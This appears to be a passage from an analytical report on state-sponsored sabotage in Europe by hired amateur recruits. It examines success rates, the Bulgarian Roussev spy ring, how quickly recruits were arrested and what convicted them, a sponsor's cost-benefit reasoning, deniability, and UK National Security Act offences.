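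A plot can also fail after recruits have completed many of their tasks. Lithuanian prosecutors say that from the summer of 2024 a group of people from eight countries gathered information about two men whom others planned to kill. The targets were Ruslan Gabbasov, a Russian opposition activist, and Valdas Bartkevičius, a Lithuanian who helps Ukraine. In early 2025 Gabbasov was alerted by a tracking device he found in his car and went to the authorities, according to Diena.lt's *Teismui perduota visuomenininko Valdo Bartkevičiaus nužudymą planavusių asmenų byla*. Police arrested the main suspects that March.

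### What the datasets say

The closest available estimate of a success rate comes from ICCT and GLOBSEC's first report (2025), which covers January 2022 to July 2025. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) quotes its finding that 89 of 110 incidents were "carried out successfully" and 21 were foiled, a success rate of 81 percent. "Successfully" seems to mean only that nobody stopped the attack, so the 89 may include fires that did little damage. The researchers think the number of foiled plots is "significantly higher" because intelligence services do not always disclose them.

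The 81 percent also mixes easy tasks, such as painting a wall, with hard ones. Hvylya's *110 sabotage acts in three years* summarises a PISM paper that probably uses the same data, since it also has 110 incidents, 20 of them in Poland. It lists 34 cases of arson or explosives, 27 of vandalism, 21 of sabotage and 20 of public disorder. If all 47 cases of vandalism and public disorder succeeded, then 42 of the other 63 tasks did too, or 67 percent. The 110 "acts" in the title also include plots that the authorities stopped, such as preparations to kill Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall.

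European security services, by contrast, say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. That would put the success rate below 50 percent. The services know about plots they have never made public, so they may well be right. But they have an interest in appearing effective, and they may count as prevented some plots that the recruits would have abandoned anyway.

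The other datasets do not establish how often recruits succeeded. The Associated Press counted one arson or explosives plot in 2023, 26 in 2024 and six in 2025 up to December, but its totals combine completed attacks and foiled plots. ACLED's list includes only incidents that did damage or caused significant disruption, so it should omit both attempts in Šiauliai and will make recruits look more successful than they are. CSIS and IISS have shown how the number of incidents changes from year to year, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many recruits there were.

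There is no reliable overall rate, because only the handlers know how many people accepted a task.

### Why the known cases mislead

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the public record contains 100 tasks, of which recruits completed 80 and failed at 20. The record misses some recruits who accepted a task, perhaps took some money in advance, and then did nothing. It also misses some recruits who completed a task that police mistook for an accident or an ordinary crime. The true rate is:

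(known completed + hidden completed) ÷ (all known tasks + hidden completed + hidden failures)

| What the record misses (all numbers invented) | Hidden completed | Hidden failures | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| A few dropouts | 0 | 25 | 80 of 125, or 64% |
| As many dropouts as known tasks | 0 | 100 | 80 of 200, or 40% |
| A great many dropouts | 0 | 700 | 80 of 800, or 10% |
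| Many attacks that police never linked to the sponsor | 100 | 0 | 180 of 200, or 90% |

A researcher could not tell from the public record alone whether recruits were 10 percent or 90 percent reliable, because the record would be the same in either case.

Both kinds of hidden case exist. Ashton Evans later claimed that he had only been stringing Earl along, and the public might never have heard about their deal if police had not arrested Earl. In Latvia, a group allegedly set fire to a company involved in a defence project in autumn 2023, but the authorities detained three of the four suspects only in spring 2025. ICCT added the case in February 2026, as one of 29 older incidents that its first count had missed.

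Hidden failures probably outnumber hidden successes, so the known cases probably overstate how reliable recruits are. A fire leaves damage that police can investigate again years later, whereas a recruit who stops answering messages may leave no evidence except on their own phone and the handler's. Estimates of reliability also depend on whom researchers count as a recruit. The hundreds of Israelis who ignored a message from an Iranian handler never accepted a task, so they should not count as failures.

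### The Roussev ring

Most of the recruits in these cases were both far from their handlers and new to the work, so it is difficult to say which caused their failures. The Bulgarian ring led by Orlin Roussev helps to separate the two causes because it was a retained network, whose members also took their orders from a distance but worked together for more than two years. The judge who sentenced its six members in London in May 2025 described what they did in each of six operations (Hilliard, 2025, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

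Roussev received his instructions in messages from "Rupert Ticz", an intermediary for Russian intelligence who prosecutors say was Jan Marsalek. Roussev gave tasks to the others, usually through Biser Dzhambazov, who also supervised them.

| Target | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christo Grozev, an investigative journalist | Follow him; Marsalek and Roussev also discussed kidnapping him | They followed him in Austria, Spain and Montenegro, but did not kidnap him |
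| Roman Dobrokhotov, also a journalist | Follow him | They photographed him on a flight and saw the PIN of his phone |
| Bergey Ryskaliyev, a Kazakh exile in London | Find his new flat | No sign that they saw him or found it |
| Kazakhstan's embassy in London | Stage a false protest, so that Russia could offer information on the culprits | Only photographs |
| Patch Barracks, a US base near Stuttgart | Collect data from the phones of Ukrainian soldiers | They scouted the base and bought cars, but police arrested them first |
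| Kirill Kachur, a Russian in Montenegro whom Moscow wanted back | Find and watch him; Marsalek wanted him kidnapped | They identified three addresses and coordinated with a Russian team |

The ring carried out the surveillance in three of the six operations. It was not especially quick. Marsalek asked about spying on the base in October 2022, but the ring had still not taken its equipment to Germany when police made their arrests on 8 February 2023, the day the group was due to start work there.

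But the ring could do things that would be surprising from a stranger recruited on Telegram. Katrin Ivanova was on the same flight to Valencia as Grozev, and two others helped her follow him from the airport. The group rented premises opposite his home in Vienna and had several people watch him over many months. The sponsor evidently wanted more of this. Ivanova received at least €149,978 and Dzhambazov just over €204,000 from Roussev, although part of the money covered expenses. Hilliard took the payments as proof that someone valued the work.

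The search for Ryskaliyev failed but still harmed him, because he later paid for better security and moved his office. Grozev had to leave his home in Austria and live apart from his family. These effects came from the men learning about the surveillance, so the sponsor may not have planned them.

The ring's record suggests that distance alone does not make recruits useless. The ring had a manager in Britain, equipment and time to learn. The people who went to Šiauliai had scouts, replacements and an inspector, but they failed because of a few passers-by and a badly made fire. In the August 2026 drone attack on a cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport, a man whom one press account calls a GRU officer reportedly organised the logistics in person, but the drone's explosives did not go off.

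However, the ring mostly watched people and never carried out the kidnappings that Marsalek and Roussev discussed, whereas the men in Šiauliai had to destroy something. Roussev told the court that he had suggested harming people only to please Russia. If that is true, a sponsor can't fully trust what a retained agent promises either. Inexperience is probably a bigger cause of failure than distance, but researchers would have to compare experienced and one-off recruits doing the same kind of job to be sure.

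## How quickly were recruits caught, and what gave them away?

Police have arrested some recruits on the day of the attack and others more than a year later. Eight of the ten cases below led to an arrest, and in those the median time from the first attack to the first arrest was about two weeks. The median for all attacks must be longer, because unsolved attacks have no arrest date and are left out. No arrest of a handler has been reported in any of the ten cases.

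### Ten cases

The table gives the time from the first attack to the first arrest. Where police have made no arrests, it gives the date by which they had identified suspects.

| Case | First act | First arrest or identification | Interval | Recruits | Intermediary | Handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt at Šiauliai, Lithuania | 17 September 2024 | Same day | 0 days | Arrested | Arrested in Spain, handed over May 2025 | At large |
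| IKEA, Vilnius | 8 or 9 May 2024 | About 13 May 2024 | 4 or 5 days | Arrested | None reported | No arrest reported |
| Starmer fires | 8 May 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 5 days | Arrested | Carpiuc, 17 May | Unidentified |
| Latvian railway fires, two men | By late August 2025 | Early September 2025 | 1 to 2 weeks | Arrested | None reported | No arrest reported |
| Alexander Granovsky, Israel | From late November 2024 | 15 December 2024 | At most about 3 weeks | Arrested | None reported | No arrest reported |
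| Leyton warehouse | 20 March 2024 | 10 April 2024 | 21 days | Arrested | Earl and Reeves | Known only by usernames |
| Riga railway fires, four men | October 2025 | January 2026 | 2 to 4 months | Arrested | Already in prison | Unidentified |
| Latvian group | Autumn 2023 | Spring 2025 | 15 to 21 months | Arrested | Caught | No arrest reported |
| Polish railway | November 2025 | Identified by February 2026 | No arrest | In Belarus when last reported | None reported | No arrest reported |
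| Leipzig airport | 4 August 2026 | Identified by 2 September 2026 | No arrest | At large | Alleged coordinator at large | No arrest reported |

Some of the dates are approximate. Polskie Radio dates the IKEA fire to 8 May, while an Associated Press report in Newsday dates it to 9 May. For the two men in the shorter Latvian railway case, the count starts when police opened their investigations, as reported by the Latvian State Security Service (VDD, 2026).

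The interval also depends on whose arrest one counts. According to the Central Criminal Court, police arrested Dylan Earl, the organiser, 21 days after the Leyton fire, Jake Reeves after 29 and Nii Mensah after 30. Jakeem Rose, who lit the fire, and Ugnius Asmena, who waited in the car, remained free for 134 days. In the three weeks before his arrest, Earl commissioned reconnaissance in Mayfair and agreed a price for the next attack.

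An attack on a prime minister's home gets more attention than most, and counter-terrorism detectives arrested both men in the Starmer case within a week of taking over the investigation (Sims, 2026, *Duo jailed over arson attacks targeting Prime Minister’s properties*). The Riga railway fires began as several ordinary police cases, which investigators joined when they discovered that the same man had taken part in all four fires (VDD, 2026). Three of the fires were in October 2025 and one was in January 2026, the month of the arrests.

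Some attacks on minor targets are solved quickly, though. Police solved the other Latvian railway case as ordinary arson, without needing to know who was paying. They caught the two men within days of opening the case and found evidence of a link to Russia only afterwards.

### The Latvian group

In autumn 2023 a couple set fire to a tent hangar in Latvia belonging to Pilot Automotive Labs Europe, a company involved in developing unmanned vehicles. VDD (2025) says that a Russian intelligence service started the group behind the attack, and that the group chose the company for its work on a defence-related project.

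The group had four members. Denis Lukanenok and his partner, Karina Ivanova, eventually admitted the attack under an agreement with prosecutors. Konstantin Shiryaev drove them, and prosecutors accused Konstantin Yakubovsky of inciting the arson. Lukanenok's lawyer said that his client had been promised about €1,000 and took no interest in who was offering it, according to Jauns.lv's *Хотели заработать 1000 евро*. The court set compensation for the damage at €3,146, about three times the promised fee.

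Nobody arrested them, and in early 2024 they went on to prepare to burn a truck with Ukrainian number plates inside a critical infrastructure site, filming the site's surroundings and possible ways in. They also filmed other potential targets and sent the material to organisers in Russia. According to Euromaidan Press' *Former convicts and drug addicts*, the head of VDD said the group had listed memorials, power facilities, military sites and warehouses holding flammable goods.

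VDD opened its criminal case on 10 June 2024, between six and nine months after the fire. It detained three of the four in spring 2025, another nine to twelve months later. By then the fourth was in prison for a different crime. Roughly half or more of the time between the fire and the arrests therefore came after VDD had begun to investigate the group.

VDD does not explain the wait. It may have needed time to gather proof, or it may have watched the group to learn who was giving the orders. It says it took a wide range of measures to protect the other sites the group had scouted. If those measures were in place before the arrests, VDD acted sooner than the public record suggests, because the record shows only when it detained people.

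Euromaidan Press says the group was "uncovered in 2023", but the service did not open its case until June 2024. The service may have known something earlier, though 2023 is more likely to be the year of the fire.

BB.LV's *The case of diversions in the interests of Russia continues in Riga* (2026) reports that all four members had previous convictions, but none had come to VDD's attention before. The convictions would have been little use as a warning, since the police cannot watch everyone with a criminal record who might accept €1,000 from a stranger online.

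Ivanova at first told her lawyer that she would not admit to a crime she had not committed. In August 2026 the Riga City Court approved agreements that gave her eight and a half years in prison and Lukanenok ten. Courts had already convicted Shiryaev and Yakubovsky separately and given them shorter sentences.

### Why the real interval is longer

The average time to arrest includes only attacks that led to an arrest. An unsolved fire from 2024 has already gone longer without an arrest than most intervals in the table, but it is left out of the average. Statisticians call such cases right-censored because observation ends before the event being timed has happened.

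The effect can be large. The calculation below starts from the table's approximate intervals, treats the Polish and Leipzig cases as never leading to an arrest, and adds hypothetical unsolved attacks. The "middle" interval is the median.

| What is counted | Cases | Middle interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an arrest | 8 | About 2 weeks |
| Adding the Polish railway and Leipzig | 10 | About 3 weeks |
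| Adding 5 invented attacks that nobody solves | 15 | 15 to 21 months |
| Adding 10 invented attacks that nobody solves | 20 | None, because most cases never lead to an arrest |

With 15 cases, the middle one is the eighth, the Latvian group. Five unsolved fires would therefore raise the typical interval from two weeks to well over a year, without any change in how fast police solved the other cases.

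Recent attacks also distort the figure. An attack from August 2026 can appear in the table only with a short interval or none, because 18 months have not passed since then. Some 2025 cases will probably come to light as late as the Latvian group's did.

A standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which keeps each unsolved case in the calculation for as long as it has been open. It needs a list of all the attacks, including the unsolved ones. Germany's 320 suspected attempts in 2025 would be a poor substitute, because counting the false alarms as unsolved attacks would make the police look too slow. A list limited to confidently attributed cases would make them look too fast, because investigators often attribute a case by catching someone.

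### What convicted them

Much of the evidence in court came from the recruiting method, because the proof that a recruit had finished a job also recorded the crime. In the Riga railway case, the person setting the tasks wanted a video of each piece of equipment before approving the fire and another after it, according to BB.LV's *Поджоги на железной дороге за 250 долларов* (2026). Each job therefore produced at least two videos and a message of approval.

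Prosecutors used messages to convict people even when police could not recover all of the messages. Much of the conversation between Earl and Ashton Evans was missing, but in what survived, Earl sent Evans part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire. Police also recovered Lavrynovych's long exchange with El Money.

Security cameras filmed Mensah and Rose at the Leyton warehouse. Rose also dropped a large knife there, and police found another when they arrested him. The jury saw the reconnaissance film that someone had made in Mayfair for Earl.

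Payments can also be evidence. Prosecutors' evidence against the main arsonist in Riga included a €226 payment for his first fire, sent to his own account at Revolut's Lithuanian bank. He received nothing for the later fires, because the person setting the tasks said the videos did not meet the requirements.

Other people can also expose recruits. Reeves boasted to a close friend about working for Wagner and sent him photographs of Earl's drugs, which police later found. The teenager convicted of the IKEA fire cooperated with the authorities, and the court reduced his sentence for it.

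The evidence that convicts a recruit may not be what first led police to him. Passers-by interrupted the first pair in Šiauliai, and "Anna" in Vilnius alerted her sister to a bag of detonators. According to the Latvian investigative outlet Re:Baltica, in an account published by VSquare, a note found by accident near the Lielvārde air base led the authorities to a network that used local people for sabotage in several countries. The network had carried out an arson in Kyiv a month before the full-scale invasion.

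These examples cannot show how often any kind of evidence works, because they come from court judgments. Those leave out cases that went unsolved because a camera recorded only a hooded figure or a witness decided not to call the police.

### Residents and travellers

Recruits who live in the country they attack are easier to find. Police arrested Lavrynovych at his home in south-east London, but if the investigation had been slightly slower, they would have had to look for Carpiuc in Romania.

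ICCT expects travellers to be harder to catch, but they were caught in two of the four traveller cases in the table. Latvian officers detained the first Šiauliai pair in Riga, and the teenager who burned the IKEA store was caught on his way to Latvia with materials for another attack. The three Ukrainians whom Poland accuses of blowing up a railway line went straight back to Belarus, and the two Leipzig suspects were gone by the time investigators identified them.

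The Leipzig investigators made progress in identifying suspects without an arrest, according to The Insider. They found one suspect's DNA inside a tin that had held explosives and on an antenna fixed to a tree near the airport. They also learned that he had entered on an Italian tourist visa, which they believe the consulate in Minsk issued in April. They still doubted that they could bring either man to justice. After the 2015 hack of the German parliament, the authorities could not detain suspected agents who never returned to Europe.

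Which border a recruit crosses therefore probably matters more than whether they cross one. Within the EU, one country's police can arrest a suspect for another, as Latvia did for Lithuania and Spain did with the alleged intermediary in the Šiauliai case. Foreign citizenship also did not help two Moldovan cousins who burned the Slava Ukraina restaurant in Tallinn in January 2025. An Estonian court had convicted both by early July, according to NV's *Two GRU arsonists jailed in Estonia* (2025).

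Four cases are too few to measure the advantage of travelling. The table probably understates that advantage, because it cannot include travellers who were never identified, whereas police may still find a resident years later.

### Why police rarely reach the handler

In each of the eight cases with an arrest, police caught at least one recruit. In five of them, they also caught an intermediary, if Carpiuc counts as one. Police can reach intermediaries because they usually live in the same country as the people they hire. In the Riga railway case, the intermediary was already serving a prison sentence when he began writing to the person who set the tasks, using Facebook and Telegram. From prison he passed on the jobs and the prices, offering $400 for an electrical cabinet at a station and $250 for one beside the track.

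That person remains unidentified. On 30 November 2026 the Riga court still convicted two men of helping a foreign state, and two others had pleaded guilty earlier. In the Starmer case the judge, Neil Garnham, called El Money "a man or group about whom we know very little", according to ABC News' *Man who set fire to homes linked to PM jailed* (2026).

A recruit's phone usually contains a username and instructions, which can be enough to convict the recruit without revealing who sent the instructions. The Leipzig case is the only one in which newspapers have partly named someone who might be called a handler, the alleged coordinator Oleg L., and German officials have not confirmed the name. Even a full name may not lead to an arrest. Prosecutors in London identified Jan Marsalek as the man directing the Bulgarian spy ring, and he is still a fugitive.

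Police arrested Earl in the Leyton case in April 2024, but his handler remained free. Privet Bot, the Telegram account through which Earl had received his orders, was still advertising for recruits that July.

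## Why do states keep using people who fail and get caught?

Dylan Earl's arrest does not seem to have troubled whoever ran Privet Bot. The Leyton fire caused damage worth far more than the fee, and the British police had no intelligence officer within reach. Because sponsors deny the accusations, they do not explain their reasoning, and researchers have to infer it from whom the recruits attacked and what happened afterwards.

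### What a sponsor gets for its money

Richterova, Grossfeld and colleagues think Russia's main aims are to make supporting Ukraine more expensive for the West and to slow the delivery of military supplies. Recruits are a cheap way to pursue both aims. A former Polish intelligence officer cited by RUSI thinks money is the main motive in about 95 percent of Polish cases, so a handler can approach anyone short of money and does not need to find sympathisers.

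CNA compares the method to the way internet companies met growing demand by linking many cheap servers, accepting that some would always be broken, instead of buying ever larger ones. CNA traces the idea that enough unreliable parts can make a reliable system to the mathematician John von Neumann. As an invented example, if an untrained recruit has a 20 percent chance of burning a particular warehouse and seven recruits try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79 percent.

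The comparison with servers is weak because a failed arson can make the next attempt harder, while a broken server doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. After an arson attempt, the owner may hire guards and the police may start watching. Using many recruits also helps little against a well-protected target. If each recruit has a 1 percent chance of success, the sponsor needs about 160 attempts for an 80 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

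Failed attempts may benefit the sponsor in ways other than using up police time. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote RUSI's paper, told The Times (*Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe*, 2026) that they also create fear and test how governments respond. Sabotage can also create work for companies and regulators. After the parcel explosions of 2024, cargo operators and aviation authorities tightened security procedures in parts of the industry.

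Fear can also make a small operation look large. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) describes a petty criminal who sabotaged British naval shipyards during the American War of Independence, mistakenly believing that the American leadership fully backed him. British officers panicked and imagined a much bigger and better-directed gang. CNA thinks Russia now benefits in the same way, by getting credit for incidents it had nothing to do with.

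Another supposed benefit for Russia is that arrests make people suspicious of refugees. Many of the people Poland detained over sabotage between 2023 and 2025 were Ukrainian, and participants in RUSI's workshop saw this as a deliberate Russian strategy to turn Poles against Ukrainians. But Ukrainians are often cheaper to hire, so a handler who cared only about price would also hire many of them. Russia gains from the suspicion whether or not it planned to cause it. RUSI gives no figures on whether attitudes to refugees have changed.

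### When is an amateur the better choice?

A simple formula puts these considerations together. The expected value of one attempt, from the sponsor's point of view, is:

expected value = (p × V) − w − (a × C)

- p is the chance that the recruit succeeds.
- V is what success is worth to the sponsor.
- w is the payment, with any other expenses.
- a is the chance that others attribute the attack to the sponsor.
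- C is what attribution costs the sponsor, for example in expulsions or sanctions.

A professional has a higher p but costs more, and his arrest points more directly to the state that employs him. The sponsor should therefore choose an amateur when:

pay saved + (reduction in a × C) > (reduction in p × V)

The numbers in the table are invented. The amateur succeeds 20 percent of the time, costs 1 unit and has a 5 percent chance of exposing the sponsor. The professional succeeds 80 percent of the time, costs 30 units and has a 20 percent chance of exposing the sponsor.

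| Situation (all numbers invented) | Amateur | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Minor target: V = 50, C = 100 | 4 | −10 |
| Major target: V = 500, C = 100 | 94 | 350 |
| Minor target, harsher retaliation: V = 50, C = 300 | −6 | −50 |

With C at 100, the amateur is the better choice for any target worth less than about 73. With C at 300, neither is worth sending against the minor target. Seven amateurs sent against the major target would do about as well as the professional (358 versus 350), but there would be a 30 percent chance that at least one of them exposes the sponsor. The comparison also assumes that an amateur can damage the major target at all.

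The professional's advantage may be smaller than in the example. CNA describes a decline in the professionalism of Russian officers, citing failures such as the botched poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, which killed an uninvolved member of the public, and a failed assassination attempt in Florida. If trained officers also bungle their work, a service gives up less by hiring amateurs.

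The payment is the only term outsiders know reasonably well, and it leaves out the handler's time. Known cases probably overstate p. Only the sponsor knows V. The chance of attribution depends partly on the victim. According to RUSI, countries on NATO's eastern flank blame Russia faster and more explicitly than many Western European states do. C is hard to estimate because it includes retaliation that has not happened yet. C may shrink over time, since a government that has already expelled most of Russia's spies has few left to expel.

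CSIS takes the rise in attacks as a sign that the West has failed to coerce Russia into stopping, which in the formula means that a × C has been too small. That inference is reasonable if Russia weighs costs and benefits in this way. Duffield (2024) challenges risk-based explanations in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, arguing that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences leaders depend on for power. A leader who has told those audiences that the country is under attack may want operations that a cost calculation would rule out.

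The formula helps explain why Russia and Ukraine seem to recruit so heavily against each other. They are already at war, so being blamed for another fire does either of them little further harm. China's alleged recruiters, however, want information that only a few people have, so p for a random applicant is close to zero.

### The problem of controlling a stranger

The formula treats p as fixed, but it depends on how hard the recruit tries. Economists study this problem in principal-agent theory. A principal hires an agent who wants different things and whose effort the principal cannot observe. The principal may also be unable to tell a capable agent from a useless one before hiring. Employers face both problems, and a handler who has never met the recruit faces them in an extreme form.

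Trial tasks help handlers choose recruits, and requiring proof of completion encourages effort, because handlers pay for results they can see. Paying by results also shifts the risk of failure to the recruit.

Paying recruits for film of an attack gives them a reason to make a good film, but not necessarily to do serious damage. Mohammed Taha's staged attack on an empty house satisfied an Iranian handler without harming anyone. Recruits who can choose their targets also have a reason to choose easy ones. El Money apparently made payment depend on press coverage as well, which is harder to fake but depends partly on what editors choose to publish.

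Recruits also have to believe that the handler will pay. If a recruit is offered £3,000 and thinks he has a one in three chance of receiving it, the offer is worth only £1,000 to him, before he considers the risk of prison. Handlers who cheat should in theory find it harder to recruit, but they can change their usernames, and a recruit who has committed arson would risk incriminating himself by warning others publicly.

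The Kremlin has a similar principal-agent problem with the intelligence officers who design these operations. CNA argues that Russian services reward officers for following orders and meeting quotas, and often overlook failures. KGB officers had annual recruitment quotas, and CNA thinks something similar probably exists today. Corrupt officers can also keep part of the money meant for recruits. An officer may therefore benefit from 20 failed operations that do nothing for Russia.

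Quotas could explain why the attempts continue even without a clever strategy. CNA's evidence for this is indirect, and it is a guess that the KGB's quotas have current equivalents. But the pattern in Europe, with many small incidents and some duplication, fits quotas at least as well as a master plan. The Moscow Times' *Europe's Anti-Russian Sabotage Plans Miss the Real Problem* (2025) points to the long rivalry between the GRU and the FSB, which now seem to operate in the same places and recruit from the same pool.

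### Can a state gain from being suspected?

*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that leaders have used many covert operations that never had the plausible deniability states are usually assumed to want. It distinguishes whether others can see a state's involvement from whether the state admits it, which the usual definition of deniability treats as one thing. Large operations such as American support for Afghan fighters in the 1980s were visible to all the relevant parties, but Washington hinted at its role without formally acknowledging it.

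British officials drew a similar distinction in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody would suspect Britain or, at worst, nobody could prove its involvement, and "deniable" if its involvement was probable but ministers could still deny it in Parliament without too much political trouble.

According to Cormac and Aldrich, a state can benefit from a denial that nobody believes. It can show resolve without starting a war, because the other side is not forced to respond to an admitted attack. It can test institutions such as NATO, which need their members to agree on what happened before they act. It can also seem more powerful than it is. The KGB regarded some forgeries as successful even after exposure, because they might still remind the victim of real American misdeeds.

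The targeted state may also prefer to leave the sponsor's role ambiguous. Naming the sponsor creates public pressure to retaliate, and a government that does not want to retaliate has a reason to wait for better evidence. This gives the sponsor some protection even when it has been careless.

Being suspected helps only some operations. Cormac and Aldrich note that covert action sends a message only if the other side sees and understands it, and that British raids on Indonesia in the 1960s failed as a signal because communication inside the Indonesian army was so poor. A factory fire that everyone takes for an electrical fault sends no message either, so if Russia wants to frighten arms companies, it helps if they suspect Russia.

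Exposure does harm, however, when the attack is supposed to look like somebody else's work. The people who painted Stars of David on buildings in Paris in 2023 were caught in the act. CNA notes that the quick exposure of the Russian connection undermined the attempt to make the graffiti look like home-grown antisemitism. Direct Action UK, the fake far-right group for which Roman Lavrynovych put up posters, would have been worthless if its audience had known who ran it. Such operations need the older sort of deniability, which disposable agents often fail to provide.

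So treating every exposed operation as a deliberate signal gives Russia too much credit. Rovner and colleagues make the same point about saboteurs in general, who may be exposed simply through poor tradecraft. *Russia's low-level agents* found that inconsistent security by Russian intelligence officers made it harder for Moscow to claim ignorance. That inconsistency looks more like carelessness than a wish to be noticed, although a service that benefits from exposure has less reason to be careful.

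### The case against the method

Retaliation is the most obvious drawback of using agents who get caught. Germany and Poland have both closed Russian consulates after attacks they blamed on Moscow. But some measures probably hurt the Kremlin less than they appear to. In November 2025 the EU restricted multiple-entry visas for Russians and linked the decision to sabotage, but according to The Moscow Times, the main users of these visas have been journalists and dissidents whom Russia had driven out. The Kremlin is unlikely to mind their difficulties.

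The formula also leaves out a problem that Riehle stresses in The Moscow Times, which is that an arrest alerts the other side and lowers the chance of success for every later recruit. Captured recruits can also change sides. After the Second World War the Soviet Union recruited Japanese prisoners of war and sent them home as agents. The same KGB officer eventually handled two of them, Masaji Shii and Mitsuhashi Masao. Shii got a job as a linguist with US Army counterintelligence and did it serious damage, while Mitsuhashi was secretly working for the Americans. A service that assumes from the start that it will lose its recruits would miss an agent as useful as Shii, but Mitsuhashi's case shows why it might not want to trust them very far.

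Recruits have also done little to stop supplies reaching Ukraine. A Moscow Times article on sabotage plans in Europe argues that if Russia wanted to stop these supplies, it would concentrate on bottlenecks and logistics hubs, where fairly simple disruption could cause long delays. It contrasts this with Ukraine's attacks on Russian railways, one of which interrupted supplies between Oryol and Kursk for several days in May 2024. Russia may lack the people for such a campaign, or it may be satisfied with causing unease.

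Rovner and colleagues think that an operation big enough to change a government's policy is likely to be discovered, and that one small enough to stay hidden will not change it. They conclude that sabotage works best in support of something else, such as a military offensive or diplomatic pressure, and that the cost of these attacks is tiny compared with the cost of the war. This is a strong argument against expecting arson to end Western aid, but a weaker one against a sponsor who wants many small benefits and doesn't expect any of them to be decisive.

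The greatest danger for the sponsor is that a recruit kills many people. The fires in Kentish Town and Leyton both endangered people nearby. An untrained person cannot judge how a fire will spread, and a handler abroad cannot call him off. In the example with invented numbers, an amateur attack on a minor target was worth 4 units. If each attack also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster in which the sponsor lost 10,000 units, the expected loss would be 10 units per attack, more than the attack was worth, and the sponsor should not order any. A service that has got away with 100 fires might not notice this, because the disaster would probably not have happened yet.

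Critics also say that sabotage could strengthen support for Ukraine, but there is better evidence that sabotage has not weakened that support. In May 2025, CNA found no visible results from Russia's influence operations. Most EU governments were still committed to aid, and polls showed sustained public support. Rovner and colleagues also call sabotage ineffectual at weakening support. However, stable support does not prove that sabotage has caused a backlash.

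### Is hiring professionals a sign of failure?

If Russia is moving towards more experienced cells, as Poland's security agency says, one explanation is that amateurs failed because they couldn't reach hard targets, police learned to recognise them, and owners of likely targets improved their security. On this view, Russia tried a cheap method and then returned to an older one.

The same move could also mean that the method worked. Russia may have learned from cheap tasks which recruits were worth training, as Riehle would expect, and how little European governments would do in response. In the formula, failure would mean that p for amateurs has fallen, while success would mean that the service has found better people more cheaply or now fears retaliation less. Russia may also want to hit more valuable targets, which would favour professionals even if amateurs were doing as well as ever.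 The service's needs may have changed while it was rebuilding the networks it lost through the expulsions.

The best clue is that Russia still hires amateurs. In August, UnHerd (2026) attributed a reported new wave of attacks on the European defence industry to local gang members and disposable recruits. This suggests a division of labour, in which Russia uses amateurs for targets where failure hardly matters and trained people for the few that are worth the extra cost and risk. If amateurs had simply failed, Russia should be using fewer of them.

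## What crimes do recruits commit, and can the sponsor's role be proved?

A court can usually convict a recruit without knowing who hired him, because setting fire to a warehouse is a crime whatever the reason for it. Spying and sabotage offences are harder to prove, because most require the accused to have known something about a foreign state's role or to have wanted to help one. A recruit who thought he was burning the property of a "bad person" meets neither condition. A handler's false name and cover story may therefore protect the recruit as well as the sponsor.

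Prosecutors often have to choose between an ordinary charge that leaves the sponsor out and a state-threat charge they may fail to prove. British and German courts dealt with both kinds of charge in 2025 and 2026.

### Britain's National Security Act

The *National Security Act 2023* replaced Britain's older spying laws and added offences that suit hired amateurs better. Four of its main offences are:

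| Section | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1: protected information | The person obtained or disclosed it for a purpose they knew, or ought to have known, would harm Britain's safety or interests, and the foreign power condition applies | Life |
| 3: assisting a foreign intelligence service | Conduct of any kind, intended to give the service material help with activities related to the UK | 14 years |
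| 17(2): agreeing to accept a benefit | The person agreed to take money or another benefit from a foreign intelligence service, and knew or ought to have known where it came from | 10 years |
| 18: preparatory conduct | The person prepared acts such as serious violence, or acts that endanger life, for a foreign power | Life |

The "foreign power condition" in section 31 is also part of the sabotage offence in section 12. The conduct must be for or on behalf of a foreign power, for example because a foreign power instigated it, and the person must know this or, "having regard to other matters known to them ought reasonably to know" it.

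The test is what a reasonable person would have concluded from what the recruit actually knew. Recruits whose contact had a Russian flag on his profile, as the handler of "Anna" in Vilnius did, would struggle to claim that they never thought Russia might be involved. A recruit whose friend offered him money to start a fire and said nothing else probably knew too little to meet the test. The wording seems to favour recruits who ask no questions, although a jury might not believe that they were as ignorant as they claim.

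Professionals have less excuse for not knowing whom they work for. The government's *A guide to the National Security Act 2023 for security professionals* tells them to establish who a client is and whether the client is part of a foreign power. A private investigator who has read that advice will struggle to explain why he didn't ask.

Prosecutors can also satisfy the condition without proving that anyone gave an order. Under *Foreign power condition and foreign power threat activity*, the part of the Act that contains section 31, it is enough that a person intends to benefit a foreign power, and prosecutors need not identify which one. This helps in cases against volunteers, but not against people who only want the money.

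### What Earl and Reeves admitted

Dylan Earl and Jake Reeves, who organised the Leyton warehouse fire, were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023 for activity linked to a foreign state, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Both also admitted aggravated arson, which here meant setting a fire while reckless about whether it endangered life.

Earl pleaded guilty to preparatory conduct under section 18 for the planned attacks in Mayfair. He denied assisting a foreign intelligence service under section 3, and Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb ordered that charge to "lie on the file", which means prosecutors cannot pursue it without a court's permission. She explained that her sentence for the other offences already took the same conduct into account. The CPS mentions only the section 3 charge being left on file, but the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks also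 leave a section 18 charge there, presumably a second one, since she sentenced Earl under section 18 as well.

Reeves admitted agreeing to accept money from a foreign intelligence service. The charge fitted him because he learned about Wagner only after the fire and then kept discussing paid work. Prosecutors did not have to show that he received any money, and apparently he never did. He received a three-year sentence.

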